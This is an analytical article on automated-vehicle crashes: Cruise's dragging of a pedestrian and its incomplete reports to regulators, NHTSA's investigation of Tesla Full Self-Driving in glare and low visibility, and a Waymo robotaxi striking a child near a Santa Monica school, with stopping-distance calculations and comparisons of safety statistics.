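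Adding the times slightly underestimates a human driver's chances, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. If braking 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman would have been enough, a driver able to brake as effectively as the robotaxi had 2.1 seconds to respond after the Nissan hit her. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range would just have managed that. Most would not, and some might not have noticed the Nissan hit her at all, because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen. A driver who responded only when she landed in the lane would have been too late. Exponent's conclusion therefore seems right for most drivers, though the margin is smaller than its figures suggest.

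After the impact, the robotaxi did clearly worse than an alert human driver would have. Exponent found that such a driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the system registered a side impact

Cruise's software used a set of rules to choose what the car did after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

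The software located an impact by checking where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was now so close to the car and so low that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. A side impact triggered a stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal one would have triggered an emergency stop.

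The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The software therefore classed the car's position as unsuitable, and the car moved off to find a better one. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even though the software had assessed the impact incorrectly.

Exponent concluded that the software's failure to classify the woman consistently did not cause the dragging. After a collision, the software treated any object that was not a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a possible person, so it responded to an unknown object as it would to a pedestrian. The error that mattered was in locating her, which a better classifier alone would not have fixed. However, a classifier that recognised her legs under the car could have led the software to stop.

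The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The system stopped the car because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that without this response, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

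### People on the ground

Detectors learn mostly from people who are upright. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) notes that "pedestrian" usually means someone walking along or near a road, and that more vulnerable people are scarce in most popular datasets. A person lying down has a different outline and a bounding box that is wider than it is tall.

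Such images are also hard to collect. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) presents a dataset for detecting people in orchards. Every fall in it shows a mannequin, because staging falls with volunteers was too dangerous. Although the dataset was designed to include people who had fallen, unusual poses make up only about a sixth of the apple-orchard data and a seventeenth of the orange-grove data. Grass and weeds also hid more of a body on the ground, especially in the orange groves, where they grew taller.

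Even a standing person is harder to detect when partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors perform worst when something hides the lower body, as when a pedestrian stands behind a car. In San Francisco, the woman's legs were in view but the rest of her body was hidden. We therefore can't tell from the study how often a detector would recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel, but few training images are likely to show that view.

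Training on more pictures of people lying in the road would help a car detect someone ahead of it, but it would help much less once the person is underneath, where the car's body blocks most of the view. The software then has to rely on what it detected earlier. If a person was in front of the bumper a moment ago, the car has just hit something and nobody has appeared on the other side, the person is probably under the car. Cruise's system had most of this information but did not combine it.

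### When pulling over is the wrong response

After a problem, an automated driving system is designed to bring the car to a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. It often makes sense for the car to leave the traffic lane first, because another driver may hit a stationary car, and a blocked lane delays ambulances and fire engines. Cruise had a particular reason to keep lanes clear, since San Francisco officials had already complained that its cars obstructed emergency crews and traffic.

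A car that stays put after a minor bump blocks a lane for a few minutes, but a car that moves with someone underneath can kill them. If the system can't reliably identify what the car has hit, the car should therefore stay where it is, even if this means blocking lanes rather often.

Koopman would have required the car to get a human's permission before moving. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping, so a pause of even ten seconds might have prevented the dragging. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing. That would probably have worked here, but it would have removed the main point of a driverless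 taxi, and the Tempe crash showed that a safety driver may not be paying attention.

### The recall

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall covers the car's behaviour after a collision, but not its failure to anticipate that the woman might be thrown into the lane. NHTSA was already examining whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

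Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates from past driving data and simulations that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash happened after Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. One crash is too few to refute the estimate, but even at that rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have between 2 and 20 such collisions, too many for a company to dismiss as freak events.

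### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 a.m. on the day after the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials later that day. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. They planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Nobody pointed out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

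California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, gives a different account in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The department says that the video ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but could not establish which file Cruise had used and did not interview the regulators. On either account, Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged a woman and did not tell the officials responsible for the company's permit.

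The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, heard by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accuses Cruise of withholding the full story for 15 days and of misleading the public by later claiming to have shared information proactively. Cruise employees say the commission declined an offer to see the full video.

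Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash. But its written report that day omitted the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. A second report, ten days after the crash, also omitted it.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise signed an agreement accepting responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sign such agreements partly to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what any particular employee intended, though it does make an innocent oversight harder to believe.

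### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

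The fines were small by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA's order also put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years, and prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke the terms of its settlement within three years.

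GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. But Cruise had lost its California permits and more than a year of progress towards a large driverless service because of the crash, while its competitors kept driving. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year, several hundred times the total fines.

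## Tesla's camera-only driving assistance in glare, fog and dust

On 28 November 2023, low sun blinded drivers on Interstate 17 between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona, and several cars crashed. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit her at high speed and killed her. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

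According to Carscoops, the car's video shows direct sunlight hiding the road ahead, but it also shows signs of trouble. An attentive driver might have slowed down, although the Tempe crash showed that video is a poor guide to what a driver could see. Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. They settled in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, so the case produced no ruling on how to divide responsibility.

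### Driving by camera alone

Until 2021, Teslas combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. Tesla began building cars without radar that May, and later switched off the radar in older cars with a software update. FSD doesn't use lidar either, so it has to detect the road, vehicles and people from camera images alone. Tesla (2025) describes its approach to autonomy as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", and its robotaxis use the same approach.

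When Tesla gave up radar, it added degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla has not publicly explained how it works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 sets of questions, NHTSA asked Tesla about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many training images of fog, glare and dust each one had, where Tesla set the cut-off and how often each was right or wrong. These questions suggest that the software is a trained classifier with a threshold, much like a pedestrian detector, except that it classifies the quality of the view instead of detecting people.

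### Missing a person and missing the glare

A camera needs contrast to pick out a person. If the road has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian's coat has 60, the coat is 40 percent darker than the road, a contrast of 40 percent. Sunlight scattered by the windscreen and lens adds the same amount of light to both. If it adds 900, the values become 1,000 and 960, and the contrast drops to 4 percent. Fog and dust also scatter light into the camera, and they reduce contrast more the further away the person is. In fog that halves contrast every 30 metres, the contrast of a pedestrian 90 metres away falls to an eighth of its original value.

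If the contrast is too low, the pedestrian detector misses the person. Degradation detection, which should flag a view too poor to rely on, can fail at the same time. The car then treats the road as empty, because the detector can produce no boxes for a washed-out image of a person, just as it can for a clear image of an empty road.

These two failures need different remedies. A better camera or another sensor may find the person. Better degradation detection can let the car slow enough to stop within the distance it can see, though it won't help find the person. With a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car that can detect people only 50 metres ahead should drive no faster than 52 mph. At 30 metres, the limit is 39 mph. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on a cycling-law site, makes the same general point that a human or machine driver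 that can't see must slow down.

The system can also fail often to detect that its cameras can't see well, without anyone finding out. If the sun blinds the cameras for five seconds on an empty road, nothing happens and nobody files a report. Crash records include only the failures that occurred when there was an obstacle.

Making the software more sensitive also has a drawback. The sun is low every morning and evening, and drivers would learn to ignore a system that warned them of every patch of glare. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. Reducing annoying alerts would be a reasonable motive, but drivers can easily miss a silent yellow message, especially if they aren't looking at the screen.

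### How early a warning must come

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only immediately before the crash. A warning that late is nearly useless at motorway speed. The table shows how fast a car travelling at 65 mph would hit a person if the driver reacted to the alert by braking at 7 m/s². The two response times are the shortest and longest that Exponent assumed in the Cruise case for an unexpected hazard at night.

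| Alert before impact at constant speed | Impact speed, 2 s response | Impact speed, 3 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 s | 47 mph | 65 mph |
| 4 s | 12 mph | 47 mph |
| 5 s | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 6 s | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Even these figures are probably optimistic. An alert that the cameras can't see doesn't warn the driver that someone is standing in the road. The driver still has to spot the person, perhaps with the same sun in their eyes. Steering may help when there is no room to brake, but only if the driver knows which way to go.

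The design also depends on the driver watching the road. NHTSA wrote in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in. This is the same automation complacency seen in the Tempe crash, but FSD is used by millions of ordinary car owners rather than trained test operators. In an earlier message, NHTSA (2025) had told Tesla it was worried about a function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

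Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to stay attentive at all times, but has sometimes implied otherwise in its advertising. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each one is accurate. In one, Tesla claims that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". In another, chief executive Elon Musk replies to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these claims would have little reason to take over in direct sunlight.

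### The federal investigation

Tesla reported Story's death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began work on an update to degradation detection the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. It had reports of four crashes, Story's and three involving Model 3s, one of which allegedly injured someone, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

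On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of which killed a person. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened this stage, raises the concern that degradation detection fails in glare and airborne dust both before and after the update. It adds that NHTSA would look at six more recent incidents that might be related.

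Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA also didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in which the warning came late or not at all. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Most of the known harm from this fault has been to vehicles, but vehicles are much larger than pedestrians and usually easier to detect, so there is no reason to expect people on foot to fare better.

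The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes involving FSD consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for some periods. In a separate audit, NHTSA is examining numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the public versions of the federal records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily check any of this.

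The number of crashes is also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million miles of driving in glare and fog, but much less so over a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help but wouldn't show how many of those miles FSD drove with the sun shining into its cameras.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's information request were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, design changes and false alarms. As of early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

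### The dispute over radar and lidar

The more familiar of the two parts of Tesla's argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to as well. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk making this case. It is a fair argument that driving by vision alone is possible, but it doesn't show that doing so is safest. People also crash in glare, as several had on Interstate 17 just before Story died. A dazzled person can also lower the sun visor, and usually knows that they are dazzled.

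Musk also wrote that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. This is more plausible than it may sound, because a metal sign above the road can produce much the same signal on an ordinary car radar as a stopped car in the lane. The software then has to choose between the radar and camera readings.

However, the argument depends on the quality of the radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that it did, and writes that such radars are now common. Lambert overstates the exchange when he calls it an admission that radar plus vision is safer, since Musk said the opposite about the radar Tesla had. But if high-resolution radar is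 now easy to buy, Musk's reasoning favours trying it.

Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk before the change that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, test records and data behind it. Lambert infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. He may be right, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains.

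Lidar would probably have handled the glare in which Story died far better than a camera. Radar would have received strong echoes from the crashed cars and a weak one from her. That might have been enough to slow the Tesla, although carmakers often program radars to ignore stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges. Jalopnik writes that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, but lidar would have helped less in fog or dust. The case for more sensors is therefore strongest in glare.

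There are few direct comparisons. A fair test would send the same car through the same glare and fog with and without the extra sensor. Comparing Tesla's crash record with Waymo's can't replace that test, because Waymo's cars differ in much more than their sensors and have no driver to correct them. Tesla publishes figures in which drivers using FSD go millions of miles between major crashes, but BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* notes doubts about the method. Those figures also measure the system and its driver together, so a driver who brakes in time improves the record of a system that had not detected the danger.

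Tesla may already have evidence that could do more to settle the dispute than anything either side has said in public. NHTSA has asked the company how far away its system could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, using the sensors fitted since 2020, when its cars still had radar. The agency has also asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

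### Tesla's fixes and version 15

Tesla has tried to improve the cameras instead of adding sensors. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare. The network seems to use raw readings from the camera chip instead of a finished picture. This could help a lot, because processing an image for human eyes can remove small differences in very bright areas. In the earlier example, the 4 percent difference between coat and road may survive in the raw readings. But if the sun has driven both parts of the chip to their maximum, the difference can't be recovered. According to the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation in March 2026, NHTSA had no information on when cars received the update. In April 2026, Tesla executives said the company had also changed the cameras on older cars.

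Version 15 of FSD began to reach early-access users on 21 November 2026, with a wide release due in December. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases" in its announcement, while in the release notes it credited a new vision network with improving the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times. These are different measures. The first could be a score on a set of difficult recorded scenes, and the second sounds like a count of how often drivers have to take over. Tesla gave no baseline, data or method for either.

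Even if interventions really fell 25-fold, that would be weak evidence of how well the system works in glare. Drivers intervene when they notice that something is wrong. If neither the driver nor the software sees a person ahead, the car may hit that person without the driver intervening.

According to the release notes, speed control is smoother in bad weather, which could help if the car slows down when the view is poor. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. This is an odd choice, because a car at 75 mph needs about 20 metres more to brake to a stop than one at 65 mph, and a late warning leaves the driver even less time to react.

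### When only the driver says the system was on

In June 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, broke through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. The driver told police that FSD was on. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He may have been mistaken, but any driver in his position has a reason to blame the car.

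The same caution applies to a death near Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. At about 2:35 a.m., a 71-year-old man walked onto Interstate 80 from the right shoulder into the path of a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph. The only evidence that the car was driving itself, as in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), is what the 26-year-old driver told the highway patrol. The car's video shows it braking and swerving left before its right front corner hit the man. At least one other vehicle then appears to have hit him as he lay in the road, and its driver didn't stop.

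Either the driver or the software reacted to the man by braking, but the published account doesn't establish which. At 70 mph, a car needs about 86 metres to stop even if braking begins after only half a second, and the patrol has not said how far away he was when he stepped out. If the logs confirm that FSD was on, the crash will raise questions about how well it detects people in the dark. The crash would not automatically belong in the low-visibility investigation, because NHTSA's definition covers conditions that a car cannot clear, and the agency considers headlights able to deal with ordinary darkness.

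## Santa Monica, 2026: a robotaxi and a child hidden by stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road between two stopped vehicles. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and described her injuries as minor. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) adds that the first responders who examined her did not report any injuries.

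Waymo's software seems to have detected the pedestrian well, a task that Uber's and Cruise's software did badly. Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and hard braking from such a short distance is difficult to explain otherwise. Detectors tend to miss children more often than adults, but nothing suggests that this one missed her. The open question is whether the car should have been driving at 17 mph past a line of stopped vehicles outside a school.

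### Where the girl came from

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo mentions only a "tall SUV".

The NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera and the robotaxi. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, went around its front and hurried across the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban.

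A Suburban is a very large SUV, so the NTSB and NHTSA accounts probably describe the same vehicle and differ only on whether it was double-parked or queuing. The NTSB's account is more reliable because it draws on video, while NHTSA opened its case after a report from Waymo. Whether the SUV was queuing matters a little for judging the robotaxi's speed, because children are likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time. But a driver had good reason to expect children in either case.

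The 6 mph impact speed comes only from Waymo, as the NTSB gives no speed. The NTSB says the car hit the girl near its front right headlight. She was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost got past it.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres (40 feet) earlier. The robotaxi could have obeyed both limits, although Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that it had probably been speeding inside the slower zone. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 metres, which leaves more than 8 metres after the end of the zone. A car can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at less than 1 m/s². If that is what happened, the robotaxi was speeding up alongside the queue.

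After the collision, Waymo's robotaxi stopped almost immediately and stayed there, whereas Cruise's had moved off again almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the Waymo car to the kerb. NHTSA is also examining Waymo's response after the collision.

### Driving past people the sensors cannot detect

A detector can't see someone hidden behind an SUV, so the tracking and path-prediction software gets no data about that person. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, can still allow for a person who might be there. One method is to place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, assume a plausible running speed and check whether the car could stop in time if that person ran out now.

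To stop before it reaches a gap between two parked cars, a car must be at least v·t + v²/(2a) away, by the stopping-distance formula. At its current speed, it would cover that distance in t + v/(2a) seconds. A child who appears in the gap needs w/u seconds to reach the car's path, where w is the sideways distance and u is her running speed. If the car will reach the gap sooner than that, she can't get in front of it, although she could still run into its side. The dangerous period lies between these two times:

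danger interval = t + v/(2a) − w/u

A child who appears during this interval will run in front of the car too late for it to stop. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 7 m/s² and a child running at 3 m/s.

| Car's speed | Danger interval with 1 m of sideways space | Danger interval with 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.49 s | 0.15 s |
| 17 mph | 0.71 s | 0.38 s |
| 25 mph | 0.97 s | 0.63 s |

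If a child is equally likely to run out at any moment, the chance of hitting her is proportional to the interval. These figures slightly overstate the risk, because a fast child may get across before the car arrives, as the girl in Santa Monica nearly did. At 17 mph, moving over by a metre reduces the danger more than slowing to 10 mph, and doing both cuts the interval by almost four-fifths. Slowing down also makes any remaining collision less severe, and on a narrow street it is often the only choice.

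With only a metre of space, no speed brings the interval down to zero, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes start to slow the car. A planner that accepted no risk from hidden people could never drive past a row of parked cars, so planners have to estimate how likely it is that someone is there. A queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 on a Friday morning calls for a much lower speed than the same queue at midnight, and a crossing guard, an opening car door or other children on the pavement should lower the speed further.

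Waymo has not made public how its planner sets this speed. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how often they have driven through them and how they detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Driving at 17 mph where the limit is 25 could be deliberate caution, or the car may still have been accelerating out of the slower zone.

### Would an attentive human have hit her at 14 mph?

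Waymo wrote that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so if Waymo is right, the robotaxi hit her at 6 mph with less than a fifth of the energy that the attentive driver would have.

Waymo didn't name the model, but it is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo (2022) described the research behind it as peer-reviewed. NIEON represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such human driver exists.

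The model treats a driver's reaction as a change of belief. The driver first expects, for example, that the road ahead will stay clear. Surprising evidence then accumulates until the driver accepts that a collision is coming and acts. Analysts mark when the surprise begins and when it is complete, and a statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving converts the time between them into a single response time. The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising at 30 m/s³ to 8.3 m/s², and can also swerve.

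These braking values can be used to check Waymo's claim. If the robotaxi and the simulated human both brake this way and reach the girl at the same point, the robotaxi would have to start braking about 4.1 metres before that point to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The human, who slows only to 14 mph, would start about 2.1 metres before it. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second.

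Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive human would have. That is easy to believe, and if anything it overestimates how quickly a human would react. The girl was probably in view for only about a second, so a driver who needed two seconds to respond, the shortest time Exponent assumed for an unexpected hazard at night, would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

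NIEON can't show whether a careful human would have slowed down before the girl appeared. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the simulated human copies everything the automated car did before the conflict began, including its speed, so it also drives past the queue at 17 mph. They chose this to isolate how well a driver reacts to an emergency. They class "managing occlusions" (dealing with blocked views) as conflict avoidance, which the model does not test.

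A small reduction would have been enough. With the same braking distance, a car stops short of her if its initial speed is below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

Driving at the 15 mph limit, which had ended 12 metres earlier, would have met this condition. The simulated human, with slower reactions, would have needed to approach at about 12 mph. In this case, driving 5 mph slower would have protected the girl better than the robotaxi's faster reactions did. These estimates assume that she appeared when the car was the same distance away, and Waymo's speeds are rounded, so the 16 mph threshold is approximate.

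Koopman, who also criticised Cruise's design, would hold the car to a stricter standard, according to *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes. Koopman compares the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who would adapt to the setting and slow down on seeing the drop-off, before any child ran out. NHTSA is likewise asking whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at that hour.

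Many human drivers would not have slowed down. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. This is a reasonable defence of Waymo if the comparison is with typical drivers, but a weaker one by Koopman's standard, because a speed limit is only a maximum.

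In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that could address the question. ReD, or Reference Driver, also simulates how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. It comes from research with the Delft University of Technology, reported in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Waymo's announcement gives no result for Santa Monica. Running the crash through ReD, with the simulated driver free to choose its own approach speed, would be a much better test than the one behind the 14 mph figure.

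### Waymo's safety record

One collision is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians. Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death.

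Seven of the crashes injured a pedestrian, presumably including the one in Santa Monica. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes, which makes the reduction about 93 percent. Chance can noticeably affect a count as small as seven. A standard 95 percent interval for that count runs from 2.8 to 14.4, which puts the reduction between about 84 and 97 percent if Waymo's estimate of 93 crashes is correct.

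Waymo derives that estimate from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's own crashes need no such correction, since it must report them all to NHTSA.

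The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate and may not fit these cities or crashes with pedestrians. Without it, human drivers would have had about 63 pedestrian-injury crashes, and Waymo's seven would still be 89 percent fewer. The comparison also can't adjust for the time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the resulting error could favour Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars do most of their driving.

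The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and the result is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The figures ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Still, the injury-crash figure is very close to Waymo's own.

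IIHS also criticised the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging safety claims.

Streetsblog SF (2026) accepts that being safer than the average human driver is better than nothing but considers that bar far too low. The average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it easily without being especially careful. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring what its cars change on real streets, and that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

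The nearest substitute is simulation. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, took 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON, a simulated attentive driver. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 10 crashes and 84 percent for NIEON. The software's advantage was much smaller than in the comparison with average drivers. NIEON also benefited from Waymo's approach speeds, so part of its success is due to the software.

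Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths. Americans have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. But there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure pedestrians much less often than the average driver does, and the Santa Monica crash barely changes it.

### School buses

Crash statistics leave out risky driving that hurts nobody. In Texas, as in other states, drivers in both directions must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children hidden in front of it may step into the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin.

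The city's school district had documented 19 violations when Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. In one case, according to the district's letter as quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Education Week (2026) reports that the district later repeated its request and that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025.

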